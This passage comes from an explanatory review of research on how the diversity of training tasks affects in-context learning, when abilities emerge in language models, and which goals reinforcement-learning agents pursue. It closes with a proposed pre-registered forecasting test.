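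The score on new tasks therefore improved smoothly, and the threshold is the point at which more practice on the same tasks starts to help with new ones. The threshold depended on the network as well as the tasks. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 lists. Doubling the number of goods roughly doubled the threshold. A penalty on large weights lowered it but also made the predictions worse. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide the text used to train language models into tasks and measure their diversity.

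### Why a general method wins, and for how long

Later work has explained why a network would learn a general method when memorising gives a better training score. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A network that memorises thousands of tasks needs a more complicated solution than one that applies a single method to all of them. They express the balance as

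$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps and $D$ is the number of tasks. $\Delta L$ is the advantage of memorising on the training tasks, $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the penalty for its extra complexity, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are numbers fitted to data. When $\eta$ is positive, the network behaves mostly like a memoriser.

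Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the first term grows with the square root of training time, and the penalty is 100. If the first term is 50 after 1,000 steps, the general method is ahead. After 4,000 steps the first term reaches 100, and memorising starts to take over. If more tasks raise the penalty to 200 and nothing else changes, memorising starts to take over only after 16,000 steps.

With a moderate number of tasks, a network can gain a general ability and later lose it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes the same rise and fall in regression problems and explains it with a similar trade-off. Raventós and colleagues reported that networks above the threshold kept moving towards the general method, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly back towards memorising. The threshold may therefore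 depend partly on the length of training, although with enough tasks the switch to memorising could take so long that it practically never happens.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) replaced the single threshold with two. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each task was a Markov chain, defined by a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. A memorising network identifies which of its training chains produced the sequence, while a network with the general method looks back at what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence.

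With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them and never learned the general method. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, they learned the general method but later switched to memorising. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above 7,000 chains a network would keep the general method indefinitely. By their fitted formula, the general method lasts about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and about 36 times as long with 6,000.

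The lower threshold seems to depend on how quickly the part of the network that carries out the general method learns, compared with the part that memorises. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the first part, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network has room to store.

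Above the lower threshold, the number of chains had no effect on when the general method first appeared, but the length of the sequences did. In the simplest version of the theory, doubling the length from 512 to 1,024 symbols means the network takes about 1.8 times as many steps to find the method. Simple training procedures followed the theory, but more sophisticated ones departed from it. In this problem, the number of tasks helped predict whether an ability would appear and how long it would last, but not when it would appear.

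Other kinds of diversity may speed up learning. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) builds on the hypothesis that training on tasks with a common structure makes that structure easier to learn and so shortens the plateau before in-context learning appears. This need not contradict Gibson and colleagues, because they added more chains of one kind, while the newer work mixes several kinds of task.

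### Formulas fitted to some runs and tested on others

A formula that describes finished training runs may fail on new ones. In the price-list experiments, small networks trained on up to about 1,000 lists approached the general method and then moved away from it. The step at which they turned away grew as the number of lists to the power 0.47. By this rule, networks trained on 4,096 lists should turn away about 1.9 times as late as those trained on 1,024, but they did not do so within two million steps. The rule failed near the threshold, where a forecast would have been most useful.

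The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues did better on conditions it had not been fitted to. They estimated its three parameters from some combinations of training time and number of tasks, taken from 11 training runs, then used it to predict the networks' behaviour at other combinations. They did this for regression, classification and guessing the mix of balls in an urn, with networks of different sizes. In regression, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. It also predicted that the time before memorising takes over would grow faster than the number of tasks. This held well except at the last two points, where the networks switched to memorising later than predicted.

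This is good evidence that the number of tasks can help predict a change in behaviour. But Wurgaft and colleagues knew in advance which two strategies to look for, and their formula predicts only the balance between them, so it could not have predicted an ability that nobody had described. They also tested the formula only on problems drawn from the training tasks and left new tasks for later work.

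Researchers have proposed other laws and warning signs:

- *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, cites a mathematical law that relates the number of pretraining tasks to the error on new ones. The law rests on a proof about a simplified learner, so it would still need testing on large models.
- *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the change from memorising to generalising happens at the same value of its diversity measure whichever tasks researchers use for testing. A forecast of this change might therefore not require knowing the test tasks.
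- *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) proposes comparing errors on training and test tasks. If the test error exceeds the training error by more than about five times the training error, the network is probably memorising. With a training error of 0.02, for example, the warning level would be a test error of about 0.12. This check can detect a problem during training but can't predict one beforehand.

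For larger systems, the evidence is mostly curves drawn through the results of finished runs. In instruction tuning, performance rose steadily with each doubling of the number of tasks. Using that trend to forecast results for any collection assembled differently would be risky, because one large collection gave worse results than a much smaller one. The robots that learned from human video had only six levels of pretraining, too few to fit a curve and then test it.

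### Abilities that appear at random times

Even a perfect description of the training tasks may not be enough to predict when an ability will appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models from Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It used ten copies of each size, each started from different random weights.

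The abilities were simple, such as repeating a series of numbers, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people is receiving something. Copies of the same size learned to repeat the series at very different points in training. Some small copies never did, while all ten copies of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned earlier on average.

The copies learned from the same kind of text, so the range of tasks in it can't explain why one copy learned early and another late. A forecast from the training data could at best give the probability that an ability will appear by a certain step. Gibson and colleagues saw a similar split among 64 copies of their network, trained with 94 chains drawn from the same distribution. Some learned the general method early, and others did not learn it within 50,000 steps. Since 94 is close to the threshold, small differences between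 the copies probably determined which part of the network developed first.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each earlier symbol affects a prediction. To repeat a series, a model needs both a head that attends to the previous symbol and a head that attends to what followed the same symbol earlier. When the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a jump and inserted them into the same model from just before it, the model recovered most of the later performance.

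They then trained networks on artificial problems where they knew which earlier symbols mattered. On one problem, the network learned every version when each sequence had 8 symbols to choose from, but almost none within 10,000 steps when there were 32. Steering the attention heads towards the right symbols removed the long delay. These results suggest that abilities tend to appear late if they require a model to pick out a particular set of items from a long context. That might help developers forecast which abilities are difficult to acquire, but the forecast would be based on the ability itself, not on how diverse the training goals are.

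The training data can still affect timing. In a small experiment, Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained models on artificial patterns before training them on text. Some abilities tended to appear earlier, though the ability to continue a list did not consistently do so. With only four copies of the model per condition, these differences could easily be due to chance.

When skills appear at random times, a developer could still predict a model's average performance quite accurately, but not which skills it will have. Baherwani and colleagues support an earlier hypothesis that a model's overall improvement looks smooth because it is the sum of many small skills, each learned abruptly. If there are 1,000 such skills, each with an independent 50% chance of appearing by a certain step, the number that have appeared by then will almost always be between 450 and 550, but a forecast for any particular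 skill will be no better than a coin toss.

All the models in this study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Timing may become more predictable in larger models, since the larger ones here succeeded more reliably. But it could still be unpredictable for harder abilities that those models can only just learn.

### Whether the score creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that emergent abilities are a mirage caused by discontinuous scores. If a score gives credit only for a completely correct answer, it doesn't show gradual progress until the model is nearly good enough to get the whole answer right. A smoother score might show the ability developing long before it became useful. This explanation fits GPT-3's three-digit addition well, because accuracy per digit seems to rise steadily.

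The Pythia results don't fit it as well. Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the correct next word, which can rise by any amount. In their examples, this probability stayed close to zero and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next, so using a smoother score did little to help predict the jump. They also found that the jump came at different times for different examples of the same task, so an average over many examples would look more gradual than the change in each one.

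A curve can also look smooth because it averages over several copies of a model. Baherwani and colleagues build on work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that copies of the same size tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail completely. If 10% of small copies, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones succeed, the average score rises steadily with size even though each copy either succeeds or fails. A developer who trains only one large model can't tell from that average whether it will succeed.

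Both explanations could be correct for different abilities. A model may get better at long calculations one step at a time, while repeating a series needs several attention heads to work together. Developers have good reason to track smooth scores, which will reveal some abilities early, but others may appear without warning.

### What an agent can do and what it will pursue

The forecasts so far have been about competence, but an agent that can reach many goals may still pursue only some of them when it has a choice. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents choose after different kinds of training.

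Researchers trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents had one goal each. Another 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

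The agents' choices were fairly consistent, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score every object for that agent. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training on goals with a wider range of colours and shapes led agents to pursue more objects, including some that had never earned a reward, although on average they still ignored most objects.

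The order of training also mattered if the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an agent attaches a value to each feature, and the value of an object is the sum of its features' values. Training adjusts the values until the current goal is worth a fixed amount. If that amount is 1 and all features are equally noticeable, the update is

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{w}+\frac{1-\phi\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

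where $\mathbf{w}$ lists the values and $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for the others. Starting from zero, different training histories give these values:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent in the second row already values red when it starts to learn about red crosses. It therefore needs to attach less value to the cross shape, and it keeps the value it gave to diamonds. If it later has a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, it tends to choose the diamond, although its most recent training rewarded only crosses. The real agents showed all of these effects. The full model also allows for some features being more noticeable than others. Crosses had the strongest influence on the agents, and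 black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

Brown and Young tested this model on training histories it had not seen by fitting it to agents with one stage of training and predicting the choices of agents with two. The average error, on a standard measure of the difference between predicted and actual choices, was 0.19, compared with 0.38 for random guessing. The error was 0.26 for a version that considered only the last goal and 0.20 for one that considered both goals but ignored their order, so knowing both goals was much more useful than knowing their order.

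This is a successful forecast of new behaviour from training goals, but in a very simple world. The researchers trained only one copy of each agent, so they could not measure the kind of random variation found in the Pythia models. They used a single type of network, and every goal was a combination of a colour and a shape.

The experiment also shows why a test of competence can't replace a test of what an agent pursues. A researcher measures competence by asking the agent to reach a blue diamond and recording whether it succeeds, but measures what it pursues by offering several objects without asking for any of them. A forecast that an agent will be able to navigate any maze doesn't predict where it will go. Neither does the theorem that competent agents must have a world model, because agents with the same knowledge can use it for different ends.

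### A forecasting test

Researchers could test the value of goal diversity by making forecasts before they train the systems. They would first need a large collection of tasks whose parts they know, such as a generated world or a set of verifiable environments. From this they would build training sets that separate the main explanations:

- a few tasks that differ greatly from one another
- many tasks that are close variants of each other
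- many tasks that differ greatly
- one demanding task that gets harder as the system improves

Every system would get the same total training. People who had no part in the training would choose the held-out tasks, including some that need a skill no training task was designed to teach. The researchers would record how closely each held-out task resembles the most similar task in each training set. They would also set up situations where the system can choose what to pursue.

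They would then train on small versions of the sets, fit their formulas, and publish forecasts for larger versions before training on those. The forecasts would cover the average score, the probability that each ability appears, and the range of training steps in which it is likely to appear. They would compare forecasts that use a measure of diversity with simpler ones, which could use only the amount of training and the size of the model, only the number of tasks, or only the similarity of the nearest training task.

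The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is a simple way to compare the forecasts of individual abilities. A 90% forecast scores $(1-0.9)^2=0.01$ if the ability appears and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so a useful method has to score below that on average. Forecasts of timing would need a separate score that also covers abilities that never appear.

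The researchers would have to train many copies of each system to estimate how likely it is to gain an ability. If 7 of 10 copies gain it, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If 45 of 64 do, the range narrows to roughly 58% to 81%. Training that many copies is practical for small models but not for the largest ones, so the researchers could first check whether outcomes become more consistent as models grow.

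If the nearest training task predicts success as well as diversity does, that would support the view that models mainly gain the abilities they practised. If the system trained on one demanding task gains as many of the chosen abilities as those trained on many goals, breadth of goals is probably unnecessary, at least in that world. The case for goal diversity would be strongest if it improved forecasts for abilities not closely related to any training task, and if the same formula worked on a new collection of tasks without further fitting.
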